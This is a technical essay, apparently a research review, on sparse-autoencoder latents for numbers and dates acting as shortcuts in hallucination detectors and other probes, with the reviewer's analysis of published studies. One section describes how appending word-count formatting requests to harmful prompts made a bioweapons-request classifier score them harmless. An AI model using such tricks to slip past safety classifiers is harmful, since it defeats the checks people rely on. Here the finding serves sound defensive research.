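The score is 1 for a perfect answer and about 0 for guessing. The pass mark is 0.7, which with twelve passages allows one mistake, or two of the same kind. Of the 11,082 latents with descriptions, 1,772 (16%) passed. Flipping a coin for each passage would give a pass about 1% of the time, or 2% with the better of two attempts, so luck would account for only about 230 of these latents.

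Shen then compared SAE latents with the model's neurons and with random directions in its activations. For each kind, a probe selected the units that best predicted the outcome. The language model then wrote new descriptions of these units and was tested again, with ten active and ten inactive passages. The active passages in the standard version are those where the unit fires most strongly, while those in the harder version range from weak to strong activation.

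| Share of descriptions that pass | SAE latents | Neurons | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial completion, standard test | 46% | 25% | 20% |
| Trial completion, harder test | 25% | 7% | 4% |
| Sample size, standard test | 38% | 18% | 16% |
| Sample size, harder test | 16% | 7% | 7% |

SAE latents are clearly easier to describe than neurons or random directions. On trial completion, neither gap is likely to be due to chance, although on sample size the harder test didn't reliably separate latents from neurons, of which there were only 28. The comparison also seems to favor the SAE, because its 162 latents for trial completion came from a pool whose descriptions had already passed the first test, while the neurons and random directions had not been screened. Given that screening, 46% is rather low for the latents.

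Nearly half of the descriptions that worked where the latents fired strongly stopped working once weaker passages were included. This drop, from 46% to 25%, directly measures how misleading the top passages are. It matters especially for Shen's main probe, which ignores much of the difference between strong and weak firing because it records only whether a latent is among the 24 most active on at least one token.

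How easily a unit can be described also turned out to be largely unrelated to how well it predicts the label. The probe on random directions had a balanced accuracy of 62.9% on trial completion, against 64.8% for the SAE probe, a gap that could be due to chance. So a unit can carry useful information about the label even if nobody can describe it, and a good description of a latent is not evidence that the probe uses it for a sound reason.

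These results cover latents in general because Shen doesn't give separate pass rates for number and date latents. Some of the most influential latents do concern quantities or times, and two worked examples show that their descriptions can fit loosely. In a trial on rectal cancer, the latent for "prior treatment or procedure with a specific time window" is most active on a passage about chemotherapy before surgery, which gives no time window. In a trial on septic shock, the latent for "a numeric quantity of discrete components" is most active on a passage about treatment for up to 90 days. That passage contains a number, but 90 days is a duration, not a count of components. Two examples can't establish an error rate, but they show that a description can pass a test and still be wrong about the passage behind a prediction.

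### Years on which a year latent stays silent

Latents can also fire on less than their description covers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that seem to detect a word's first letter. One latent in an SAE on Gemma-2-2B fires on most words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81 as a detector of them, but it doesn't fire on "short". Another latent, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, fires instead. The "starts with S" component of this second latent's direction is about a fifth as large as the first's, but the second latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about the same amount of that information.

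To check that the model relies on the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent's direction, Chanin and colleagues set the latent to zero and saw a large effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The effect nearly vanished when they removed that component before repeating the ablation. They call this feature absorption, meaning that the specific latent has absorbed the general one.

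The sparsity penalty causes absorption, in which a general latent switches off whenever a more specific one fires. Suppose a token has a general property and a specific one that never occurs without it, and the model stores them along perpendicular directions of length one. An SAE with a separate latent for each needs both latents active with values of 1, so the penalty term $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is 2. A single latent whose decoder direction points along the sum of the two, scaled to length one, reconstructs the token equally well with a value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. This lowers the penalty, so training favours absorption. In a toy SAE with four known features, Chanin and colleagues found perfect recovery when the features were independent, but absorption when one occurred only with another.

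Years have the same structure, because every 2020 is a year. If an SAE has a latent for 2020, perhaps because the pandemic made that year so distinctive, its general year latent may well not fire on 2020. This is an extrapolation, since Chanin and colleagues tested only first letters. They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they examined, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main latents do not fire at all and a single other latent dominates.

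A gap like this would make a detector's errors depend on which years appear in the answers. Suppose 2020 is the only number in a quarter of the unsupported answers with numbers in the invented training set, and in a quarter of the supported ones, and the number latent does not fire on it. The detector then flags 300 unsupported answers and 75 supported ones. Its precision stays at 80%, which gives no sign of the problem, but its recall falls from 80% to 60%. On a new set of answers where 2020 is the only number, it would flag nothing. A classifier that also has the 2020 latent could catch these answers, but only if 2020 occurred often enough in the training data to give that latent a useful weight.

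Top passages can't reveal such a gap, because they include only tokens on which the latent fires. A better check is to put every year from, say, 1900 to 2030 into the same sentence and see which ones the latent doesn't fire on. Absorption also affects the comparison among answers that contain numbers. If an analyst uses the latent to decide which answers contain a number, the 2020 answers end up in the wrong group. A plain text search for digits avoids this problem.

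### Number features that take part in a computation

There is good evidence that models compute with some number features, and that these features don't only reflect the surface of a text. In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues studied attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another) that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as Monday into Tuesday or 3 into 4. They found such heads in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. They also found features that represent a number's remainder after division by ten, so that 7, 17 and 27 share a feature. When they edited these features by adding and subtracting directions, the output of the heads changed accordingly.

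The editing makes this case convincing. Someone who read only the top passages of such a feature might notice that the numbers all end in 7, or might just label it "numbers". But a feature that the model uses can still be a shortcut in a detector of unsupported answers, because a number's last digit doesn't show whether the documents contain that number. It is an open question whether latent 22790, the number latent in RAGLens, is any better at showing this.

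### Asking a language model which latents are relevant

When a classifier uses hundreds of latents, an analyst may also want a language model to rate how relevant each one is to the task, for instance to decide which to prune before using the classifier on new data. The prompt might contain the task, the latent's description and a four-step scale: 0 for unrelated, 1 for loosely related, 2 for related and 3 for directly relevant. The analyst then drops the latents that score 0 or 1.

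A model given only the task and a latent's description can rate only the description. For the task of recognising news articles, the Llama-3.1 latent with three descriptions might get a 1 when described as "dates and numerical data" and a 3 when described as "bylines", although the latent is the same. For a detector of unsupported answers, the latent with "factual statements" in its description could easily get a 3 for that phrase alone. The misdescribed Italian latent from Kantamneni and colleagues' study would probably get a 0. Better descriptions would reduce such errors, and the model could also read passages that activate the latent, including those that activate it only weakly.

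But even a perfect description leaves out most of what makes a latent a shortcut. The rater has seen no data, so they can't tell whether the latent's link to the label holds in another population. Shen used a simple relevance filter of this kind, in which a language model sorted the 1,772 latents that had passed into 1,600 with clinical content and 172 that reflect the registry's formatting. The trial-completion probe could use only the first group. One of its largest weights belongs to a latent for time intervals after procedures or events, which multiplies the odds that a trial stops early by 1.34. These intervals are clearly clinical content, but they could predict early stopping either because they make patients harder to recruit or because they are common in cancer trials, which often stop early in this data set. In the second case, the latent could be useless within cancer trials, and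 a rater would still have good reason to give it a 3.

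## Number and date latents in hallucination detectors

Most of the direct evidence on number latents in classifiers comes from RAGLens, which detects hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation. In this setup, a language model is given documents, usually picked by a search system, along with a question, so that it can answer from them instead of from memory. The model may still contradict the documents or add details that they don't contain, and researchers call both errors hallucinations.

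### RAGTruth and RAGLens

Xiong and colleagues trained RAGLens mainly on RAGTruth, a collection of annotated answers from six language models. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that RAGTruth's 2,965 prompts fall into three tasks. In question answering, the model answers an everyday question from a few short passages. In data-to-text writing, it turns a business's record from the review site Yelp into an overview. The record is JSON text with named fields such as the address, opening hours and average rating. In summarisation, the model condenses a news story.

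RAGLens is trained on one label per answer, so a latent can appear to detect hallucinations when it fires on a correct number. For example, Llama-2-7B wrote an overview of an Indian restaurant in Santa Barbara whose record lists a rating of 4.5 stars and no WiFi. The overview gives the correct rating but says the restaurant has free WiFi. The whole answer is therefore labeled unsupported, and a latent that fires on "4.5" counts as having detected the error.

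RAGLens scores an answer by feeding the instruction, the documents and the answer to a language model and reading the activations at one layer. For Llama2-7B it uses layer 15, where a public SAE has 131,072 latents and keeps 192 of them active at each token. RAGLens max-pools each latent over the answer tokens only, so the documents affect the score only through their effect on the answer's activations. It then selects 1,000 latents by their mutual information with the label.

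The additive model fits its curves in up to 1,000 rounds of small corrections, using a tenth of the training answers to check progress. Each finished curve is a step function with at most 32 steps.

RAGLens had an AUC of 0.8413 on Llama2-7B's answers in the RAGTruth test set, compared with 0.7458 for ReDeEP, the best of the twenty other methods tested. RAGLens's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported answers, was 0.7576.

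### What latent 22790 responds to

Latent 22790 belongs to a version of RAGLens that uses Llama-3.1-8B. The more strongly it fires, the higher the predicted risk of hallucination. Xiong and colleagues give two examples. In one, the answer states an age of 34, but the source mentions no age. In the other, the latent fires on "released in", before a month that the source doesn't mention.

GPT-5 wrote the description, "unsupported numeric/time specifics", after reading 24 passages from the training data. Twelve were the passages on which the latent fired most strongly, and twelve came from across its range. The prompt said that the latent was related to hallucination and asked which kind it detects, if any. A model given this hint and several invented ages will probably write "unsupported", even if the latent also fires on ages that appear in the documents. The hint did not fully determine the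 descriptions, though, since GPT-5 described another latent, 17721, as firing on important words that are grounded in the documents.

Xiong and colleagues then checked the description on 24 answers from the test set. GPT-5 received the description and the answers, each with its three most active tokens marked, and predicted how strongly the latent would fire on a scale from 0 to 5. Its predictions correlated with the real values at 0.67. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.85.

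The bigger limitation is the choice of answers. Eight had the strongest activations and 16 covered the rest of the range, but the design didn't vary whether the numbers were supported. A description such as "a number or date is about to follow" might have predicted the activations just as well, and the paper doesn't report testing one.

They also searched 10,000 conversations from a public chat collection for strong activations of the latent, and concluded that it fires when the model is about to produce numbers or dates that are probably invented. In one case that fits well, a user supplies the transcript of a short visit to a doctor, and the model's note says that the symptoms have lasted two days, which the transcript does not mention. In a less clear case, the latent fires on "Monat" (month), just before "März 2023", in the summary of a German phone bill. Phone bills normally have dates,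 so March 2023 may well be correct.

A latent also cannot detect, at the token before a number, whether the model will copy that number correctly. Suppose the documents give somebody's age as 34. The activation at "of" in "at the age of" depends only on the documents and the words so far, so it is the same whether the model then writes 34 or 43. The latent could detect at that token when the documents contain no age, but to detect a copying error it would have to fire on the number itself or on a later token.

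### Changing the latents and changing the documents

In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues set latents to fixed values and let the model continue from the middle of a sentence. They did this for latent 22790 and for latent 71784 in Llama2-13B, the latter described as "hallucinations on day/time (hours) and ratings". The documents gave no age or release date and listed the restaurant's Monday hours as "0:0-0:0", which Xiong and colleagues take to mean closed.

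| Latent and start of the text | Set to −20 | Set to 0 | Set to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22790, "age of" | 30 | 25 | an unspecified age |
| 22790, "scheduled to be released in" | 2016 | the future | an unspecified time frame |
| 71784, "Restaurants Hours:" | 11:00 AM to 21:00 PM, Monday to Sunday | the same | Monday: 0:00 - 0:00 |
| 71784, "no information available for the business's hours on" | Mondays | Mondays | holidays |

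With only two prompts per latent, these results can only be suggestive. In the detector, a high value of latent 22790 counts as a sign of invention, yet forcing the value up made the model avoid invented numbers. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the latent reflects the model's awareness that a number may be made up. The output "unspecified" gives this some support because it marks information as missing, whereas a latent that merely prepares for a number might be expected to produce a different number.

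Suppressing the latent had a weaker effect than the paper's summary implies. With the latent suppressed, three of the four outputs contain an invented number, but the fourth, "in the future", doesn't. The experiment also didn't include a prompt whose documents give the age. If forcing the latent up still produced "an unspecified age" on such a prompt, the latent would be making numbers less likely in general, and the result would be little evidence that it tracks whether the documents support a number.

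Increasing latent 71784 moved the model's output closer to the record on one of the two prompts. On the other, the model replaced a claim about Mondays with a claim about holidays, which was little or no improvement. This latent typically fires only once the model is already writing the wrong time or rating, so Xiong and colleagues consider it impractical to prevent the error by intervening on it.

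Their experiment on a third latent, 37877, also in Llama-3.1-8B, comes closest to comparing supported with unsupported numbers. GPT-5 described the latent as firing on precise numbers without grounding in the documents. They kept the answer fixed and edited the documents to change the support for its number.

In a summary about a military medal, the source dates eligibility back to January 1, and the answer adds the year 2021. The latent's value on the date dropped when Xiong and colleagues added 2021 to the source, but stayed high when they added 2023 instead. In an overview of a Mexican restaurant, the answer gives the Saturday closing time as 4:00 PM, while the record lists 15:30. Changing the record to 16:00 lowered the latent, but changing only the opening time did not. The last answer puts the soft-ball stage of boiling sugar at 245–250°F, a range the documents give for the firm-ball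 stage. The latent fell when the edited passage gave this range for the soft-ball stage. It also fell when the documents were missing.

This design rules out the length of the answer, the task and the presence of a number as explanations for the drop. The edits that left the answers wrong also show that editing alone doesn't lower the latent's activation. In the sugar example, the range was in the documents, but next to the wrong stage, so the latent can't simply respond to numbers that are absent from the source. The drop after removing the documents is harder to interpret, because a number with no source has no support at all. Xiong and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the latent is specific to conflicts with documents.

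The paper gives only three examples, which the researchers chose because the latent was high and the answer was wrong. This selection excludes correct numbers on which the latent fires strongly, and those numbers would cause false positives. The paper shows the latent's values only as shades of red, without numerical values.

None of the other experiments repeats the invented example's comparison among texts with numbers for latents 22790 or 71784. The RAGTruth data would allow this comparison for single numbers, because annotators marked the unsupported passages within each answer. Someone could collect every number in the test answers, split them by whether they lie in a marked passage, and compute each latent's AUC within each task.

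RAGLens can list the tokens on which its latents fire. Xiong and colleagues gave this information to Llama2-7B and asked it to revise its answers. Two people checked 45 of the answers and found hallucinations in 32 of the originals, in 28 after a general warning, and in 25 when the warning also named the suspicious words. A model can lower this count by deleting every number it is warned about, including correct ones, and the paper doesn't report how much correct detail the revisions removed.

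### What the task alone predicts

Dubanowska and colleagues examined how the link between task and label in RAGTruth affects detectors. For Llama2-7B, 86% of answers are unsupported in data-to-text, 52% in question answering and 46% in summarization. They therefore tried a naive classifier that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. Its AUC on the test set was 0.712.

Their figures imply a test set of 150 Llama2-7B answers per task, of which 123, 52 and 51 are unsupported. The naive classifier flags 123 of the 226 unsupported answers (54.4%) and 27 of the 224 supported ones (12.1%), so

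$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + 0.544 - 0.121}{2} = 0.712$$

ReDeEP, a hallucination detector that does not use an SAE, combines a measure of the model's attention to the documents with a measure of how far the model's stored knowledge changes the output. Dubanowska and colleagues found that it had an AUC of 0.73 on all tasks together, but 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. Most of its apparent performance came from telling the tasks apart, which is easy to do from activations. A logistic regression on Llama2-7B's last layer recognised the data-to-text task with an AUC of 1.0.

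RAGLens clearly detects more than which task an answer comes from. Even if it ranked every data-to-text answer above every other answer, as the naive classifier does, it would still have to order about 78% of the remaining pairs correctly to reach 0.8413, whereas guessing would get 50% right. The extra signal could be real evidence of whether the source supports the answer, or another shortcut such as length or the presence of numbers.

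The lead looks smaller for yes-or-no verdicts. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a classifier on SAE latents and report an AUC of 0.711. This equals the balanced accuracy implied by their precision and recall, so they seem to have computed it from verdicts rather than scores. A fair comparison would therefore use RAGLens's balanced accuracy.

| Llama2-7B's answers in the RAGTruth test set | Balanced accuracy | AUC from scores |
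|---|---|---|
| Flag every data-to-text answer | 0.712 | 0.712 |
| SAE classifier of Dubanowska and colleagues | 0.711 | not reported |
| RAGLens | 0.758 | 0.841 |

On Llama2-13B's answers, the naive classifier scores 0.809, close to RAGLens's 0.833. On Llama2-7B's answers, the naive classifier would also have been more accurate than all twenty other methods in the RAGLens comparison, so beating those methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

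### Transfer between tasks

If a detector relies on features of one task, it should do worse on another. Xiong and colleagues trained a separate version of RAGLens on each of three tasks, using Llama2-7B's activations, and tested each version on all three. The last row of the table, which is not from their paper, gives the AUC of a rule that ranks answers only by the hallucination rate of whichever of the six models wrote them. The rates are Dubanowska and colleagues' figures for the whole data set.

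| AUC | Tested on summaries | Tested on question answering | Tested on data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on summaries | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.644 |
| Trained on question answering | 0.708 | 0.884 | 0.661 |
| Trained on data-to-text | 0.539 | 0.662 | 0.845 |
| Guess from the model that wrote the answer | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The last row makes the results for training and testing on the same task weaker evidence of real skill, although the naive task rule would score only 0.5 in every column. RAGLens scores 0.881 in this series when it trains and tests on all of RAGTruth, compared with 0.841 on Llama2-7B's own answers, so these tests appear to include answers from all six models. In data-to-text, 26% of GPT-3.5's answers contain an unsupported passage, compared with 95% of Llama2-13B's. A detector that recognised each model's writing style could match RAGLens's result on this task without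 reading the record.

No experiment tests whether RAGLens does this, and one result in the table is evidence against it. If the data-to-text version had learned to recognise the models and this skill carried over to summaries, it would have scored about 0.72 on them, but it scored 0.539. Either it relied on something else, or the signs it used to recognise the models were specific to business overviews.

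Detectors transferred well from summaries to question answering, scoring 0.825, which suggests that the two tasks share some signal. They transferred less well to and from data-to-text. Transfer between data sets was also uneven. A detector trained on all of RAGTruth scored 0.802 on AggreFact, a collection of summaries from older models, but one trained on AggreFact scored only 0.533 on RAGTruth. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of tasks in RAGTruth.

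Dubanowska and colleagues got much worse results with their own SAE classifier. In five of the six transfers between tasks it flagged every answer, which gives exactly 0.5, and in the sixth it got 0.505. It flagged every answer even when they trained and tested it on data-to-text. The classifier would be useless in practice, but its scores may still have carried the signal. If all the scores had moved above the threshold but kept their order, the verdicts would give 0.5 while an AUC computed from the scores would stay high. RAGLens's transfer results are computed from scores, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

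The threshold is a weaker explanation for the classifier's result on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. After training on all of RAGTruth, the classifier flagged 53% of the unsupported answers and about 56% of the supported ones. Because the threshold split the answers roughly in half, the classifier should have done better than chance if its scores still ranked the answers well. RAGLens reports no result on SQuAD.

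The SAEs probably don't explain the difference between the two detectors, since both groups used public SAEs for Llama2-7B, apparently from the same collection. Dubanowska and colleagues tried layers 12 to 15 and either chose up to 4,096 latents by the difference between unsupported and supported answers or used all of them. RAGLens uses layer 15, with 1,000 latents chosen by mutual information. It also has the more flexible classifier, but Xiong and colleagues found that using logistic regression on the same latents lowered the AUC within tasks by only 0.04 to 0.05. Using the last token instead of pooling lowered it by 0.02 to 0.07.

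Pooling may matter more. Dubanowska and colleagues took each latent's maximum activation over the prompt as well as the answer, and this version did best on the three tasks together. A number latent then fires on the opening hours in every Yelp record, whatever the overview contains, so its pooled value indicates the task much better than it indicates invented content. This could also explain why the classifier flagged everything on a new task, where the prompts look completely different. Dubanowska and colleagues did not test this explanation or examine individual number latents.

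Their results are strong evidence that the task can inflate a detector's score on RAGTruth, but weaker evidence that SAE latents carry no transferable signal. RAGLens shows that the task does not explain all of the signal, at least in summaries and question answering. Neither study removed the number latents and measured the detector again, so it is unknown how much of the remaining signal comes from them.

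### A latent for opening hours

Of the RAGLens number latents, latent 71784 is the most likely to be detecting the task. Opening hours and ratings are fields in the Yelp records, so they appear often in overviews but rarely in news summaries. In the data-to-text task, 95% of Llama2-13B's answers contain an unsupported passage, compared with 40% in question answering and 31% in summarization.

If the latent fired on every overview and on no other answer, and each task had the same number of answers, it would have about 0.27 bits of mutual information with the label, close to the 0.28 bits of the plain number latent in the invented training set. It would easily look useful, even if it fired equally on correct and incorrect opening hours.

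The description would not reveal the problem. If the twelve strongest examples all came from Llama2-13B's overviews, there would be a 55% chance that every one contained an unsupported passage, even if the latent's activation did not depend on whether the text was supported. GPT-5 would then read twelve flawed answers that contain opening hours, under a prompt that mentions hallucination.

These rates suggest that latent 71784 detects the task, but no experiment has tested this. The intervention that made the model copy the Monday entry from the record hints that the latent detects something more specific. Of the eight additional latents that Xiong and colleagues print as representative, one responds to outdoor seating and another to opening days and amenities, which are also topics in business overviews. Latents like these would have little to fire on in summaries, which would help explain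 why training on data-to-text transfers so poorly to that task.

This explanation fits latent 22790 less well. Its examples, an age and a release date, are more typical of news than of restaurant records, so they probably come from summarization, the task with the lowest rate of unsupported answers. The latent could still be a shortcut within that task if invented details in summaries often contain numbers and correct ones don't.

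### Wrong numbers in other detectors

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, describe two number latents in a detector that doesn't use retrieval. They worked with Gemma-2-9B and 1,800 short answers to questions from the HaluEval benchmark, half of them wrong. Half of the errors concern numbers and half concern names. HalluSAE scores each latent by how much it favours the wrong answer over the right one:

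$$C_i = s_i \, d_i^{\top}(u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $s_i$ is the latent's value, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ and $u_{\text{correct}}$ are the vectors the model uses to score the wrong and the correct token. A logistic regression on the 100 latents with the largest average scores reached an AUC of 0.929 on held-out HaluEval answers. On trivia questions from another benchmark, its AUC was 0.804 according to the main results but 0.840 according to an appendix.

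One of the number latents is associated with answers of "1993", a pattern Chen and colleagues call "fixed value anchoring". They call the other "numerical shift" because it fires on answers that are off by amounts such as four years or 0.2 billion. The ten strongest activations of each latent all occur on wrong answers.

This perfect record is less informative than it looks, because the latents were selected for it. To find clear examples among the top 50 latents, they looked for ones whose strongest activations occur only on wrong answers and which fire much more strongly on wrong answers than on right ones. They report that 89% of strong activations across the 100 latents fall on wrong answers. At that rate, a typical latent would have about a 31% chance of a perfect top ten, so one would expect about 15 among 50 even if none were special.

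The examples do not fully support the latents' names. Every wrong number differs from the right one by some amount, so any number latent would appear to show a "numerical shift" if one looked only at wrong answers. Chen and colleagues do not report testing the other latent on questions whose correct answer is 1993. If it fires there too, the detector will tend to flag correct answers, and the latent is a shortcut that works only because 1993 was usually wrong in this data set.

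A simpler detector, which uses no SAE, shows this failure in practice. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, used it to study invented figures in financial summaries by Mistral-7B, an open language model, before and after further training on financial text. The detector's first level looks for amounts next to a currency sign or code, such as "USD 1.3 billion", and is supposed to flag those without a match in the source.

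When the source contained no absolute amounts, this level flagged 97% of the summaries by a version of the model trained on financial language and 0.8% of those by the original model. These flags are mostly reliable, because any amount in such a summary must come from outside the source. For excerpts from real annual reports that contained amounts, the detector flagged 35% of the original model's summaries (14 out of 40). Li and Liu attribute this rate to figures that were copied faithfully from the source but triggered the rule because of their currency format.

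## Tests of latent-based classifiers on data unlike their training set

Most of the direct evidence on number latents comes from hallucination detectors, but the most careful comparisons between latents and raw activations come from other tasks. Researchers hoped that a probe on a few readable latents would pick up fewer accidental correlations than a dense probe, which can combine thousands of activation entries in whatever way fits the training data. Even if it didn't, they hoped a person could read the latents and notice a shortcut. The results support the second hope better than the first. They mostly concern latents in general, but include a few number latents.

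### A shortcut in a bioweapons classifier

Bricken and colleagues describe their classifier for bioweapons requests as preliminary work, but it is one of the clearest cases of people finding a shortcut by reading latents. They trained a logistic regression on latents from synthetic prompts, then read the prompts on which the latents with the largest weights fired. One of these latents was the academic-formatting latent mentioned earlier, which fired on requests for things such as 2,000 words with italic headers. It had a large negative weight, which pushed the classifier towards "harmless".

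In three of the synthetic data sets, the latent was active on 10 to 15% of prompts, with a strong majority of its activity on harmless ones. Setting the latent to zero and retraining made the classifier worse on these sets. It did not make the classifier worse on two other synthetic sets, and it made no difference on prompts written by people. One would expect this pattern from a shortcut latent.

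To test how much the classifier depended on the pattern, Bricken and colleagues wrote three formatting requests that strongly activate the latent and added each to 300 harmful prompts. The classifier scored almost all of the 900 altered prompts as harmless. The same additions also caused the dense probe to misclassify harmful prompts, so it had evidently learned the shortcut too. Using latents had exposed the problem without preventing it. When they instead looked for a weakness by examining the dense probe's largest weights, they found polite closings such as "Thanks so much for your help!", but adding these changed few classifications.

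All three formatting requests contain numbers. One asks for at most 150 words and 6 to 8 keywords, and the other two mention 2,000 words. A plain number latent would probably fire on all of them, so the attack can't show whether the shortcut is based on formatting or numbers. The polite closings contain no numbers, which may partly explain why they failed. Bricken and colleagues did not look at number latents, but testing a number without a formatting request and a formatting request without a number would help settle the question.

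The same method would work for a hallucination detector. Someone could add a sentence that copies a date from the documents to each of a set of supported answers, then count how many answers the detector flags. As a control, they could instead add an equally long supported sentence without a date. All the answers would still be supported, so a larger rise in flags after the dated sentence would mean that the detector reacts to dates themselves.

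Bricken and colleagues also translated one of the synthetic sets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and encoded some of it in base64, a scheme that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The classifier on latents did better on this set than the dense probe, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.90. However, translation keeps the formatting requests and the labels, and the formatting latent still fired mostly on harmless prompts, so the shortcut kept working. The result suggests that latents can still work after a change of language, but it is no evidence that they prevent reliance on accidental correlations.

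### 113 tasks and eight shifts

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B at layer 20: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They then added logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents as further candidates, chose the best classifier for each task on validation data, and checked whether the additions raised the AUC on test data. Practitioners face the same choice between classifiers, and making it on validation data keeps the test results from influencing it.

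With plenty of balanced training data, a probe on latents was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Latents gave no consistent advantage when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

Kantamneni and colleagues also built or borrowed shifted test sets for eight of the tasks. Three contain texts translated into another language, three alter the names of historical figures or replace the figures with cartoon characters, and two contain more extreme versions of standard tests of grammar and entailment. Validation data from the training source are a poor guide to performance on these sets, so the researchers compared a dense logistic regression directly with a single probe on latents. The dense probe often generalized better to the shifted data.

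None of these shifts was designed to change how often numbers occur with each label, which is what exposes a number latent as a shortcut. Transfers between RAGTruth tasks come closer to such a test, but they also change much else.

### Removing latents that look irrelevant

Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor results on shifted data. The probes might rely on shortcut latents, or on relevant latents that don't work on the new texts. If the probes relied on shortcuts, removing those latents should help. For three tasks with poor results, they took the eight latents with the largest difference between positive and negative training texts and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe them. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the latents by the relevance of their descriptions. The researchers told o1 how the test data would change and asked it to rank latents lower if that change would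 make them spurious.

One task was to recognise English sentences containing the phrase "living room", with French translations as the shifted data. The table gives each latent's AUC when it is the only input.

| o1's rank | Description, shortened | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Locations, especially indoors, and times | 0.87 | 0.62 |
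| 3 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Parts of a house, such as the basement | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 5 | Places and attractions in travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 7 | Technical terms from computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 8 | Materials and equipment in experiments | 0.73 | 0.65 |

o1's ranking only partly matched the latents' performance in French. The latent that o1 ranked last had the highest AUC in French, though its lead over the living-room latent is far too small to matter with 300 test sentences. The rank correlation between o1's order and the French results is 0.17 for all eight latents and 0.75 without the one o1 ranked last.

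Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for the "living room" task and by 0.052 for a task about whether a passage answers a question. For the third task, recognising politicians, the paper reports an "increase" of 0.077 after pruning, but this is probably a decrease, because the paper treats the result as a failure that shows the need for all eight latents.

These gains are small compared with the original losses. Assuming the probe on one latent has the same French AUC as the latent itself, 0.64, the probe on all eight had a French AUC of about 0.62. The English AUC was close to 1, so removing seven latents recovered less than a tenth of the loss. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that shortcuts were not the main reason for the poor results.

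That conclusion is reasonable for these tasks, but pruning latents by description does not remove shortcuts whose descriptions sound relevant. The experiment also covers only three tasks, with eight latents each. A probe on hundreds of latents may contain many shortcuts whose small effects add up to a large one.

### Relevant latents that stop firing

The living-room latent illustrates the other explanation, since it is relevant to the task but brittle, rather than a shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, and the latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation. It doesn't fire on the French phrase at all.

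An AUC alone can't distinguish these two problems. A latent that either fires or doesn't, as in the invented example, has an AUC of 0.64 if it fires on 28% of positive texts and no negative ones, but also if it fires on 98% of positive texts and 70% of negative ones. The first pattern is typical of a brittle latent, which produces false negatives, and the second of a shortcut latent whose cue has become common in both classes, which produces false positives. Anyone testing a number latent on shifted data should therefore report how often it fires in each class, as well as its AUC.

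Brittle latents can be remedied by adding other latents, such as one for the French phrase, while shortcut latents also require a different remedy, either removal or better training data. Removing the living-room latent would make the probe worse in English and barely improve it in French.

A shortcut based simply on numbers may not explain why the number latent's AUC in the table drops from 0.75 in English to 0.54 in French. With 300 sentences split evenly between the classes, 0.54 is hard to tell from guessing. Numbers have nothing to do with living rooms, but the latent may have worked in English because many of the sentences without the phrase came from technical texts, which would also explain the AUC of 0.92 for technical terms. If the French sentences are translations of similar English ones, numbers should still be more common in the same class, because translation leaves digits unchanged.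 A latent that simply responded to numbers should then have kept most of its AUC.

The drop therefore suggests that this latent is brittle too. It may respond to numbers in English technical writing, or its value may depend on how the sentence ends, because these probes read latents only at the last token. The paper doesn't report how often the latent fires on the French sentences, so both explanations are guesses. A latent can be both irrelevant to the task and brittle, so its failure on new data doesn't prove that the correlation has broken.

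### Number latents among the suspects

Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for the single best latent for each task and reported some of the interesting cases. They list six latents as potentially spurious, three of which have descriptions about numbers. Because they picked cases that were interesting, we can't use these counts to estimate how often number latents are shortcuts.

The list also includes a latent for headlines from the Trump years, besides the one for Obama-era headlines discussed earlier. Its description is about dates and percentages in a political or historical context, and its AUC is 0.812. Years would be legitimate evidence, as with the Obama latent, but percentages are more doubtful because they may only reflect which kinds of stories the data contain. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so the AUC can't show whether this is the case. Headlines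 from another newspaper would be a better test, particularly if the comparison included only headlines that contain a number.

The third latent, 105150, separates text by people from text by ChatGPT with an AUC of 0.816. Its description is "statistical or numerical data and measurements", but Kantamneni and colleagues found that it fires mostly on full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and people's texts in a space, a difference that a probe on the last token can easily use. The latent is a shortcut, but apparently not a number latent. A team that trusted the description might have removed all the numbers from its training texts without removing the shortcut.

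In a fourth entry, a latent described as "cost or quantity" predicts with an AUC of 0.876 whether a question is about the duration of an event. This may be less suspicious than it looks, because a duration is a quantity.

Another latent predicts three news topics with AUCs of 0.988 to 0.991, although its description mentions mathematical and programming notation. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute these scores to differences in text length, which the description gives no reason to check.

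### Finding faults in the data without latents

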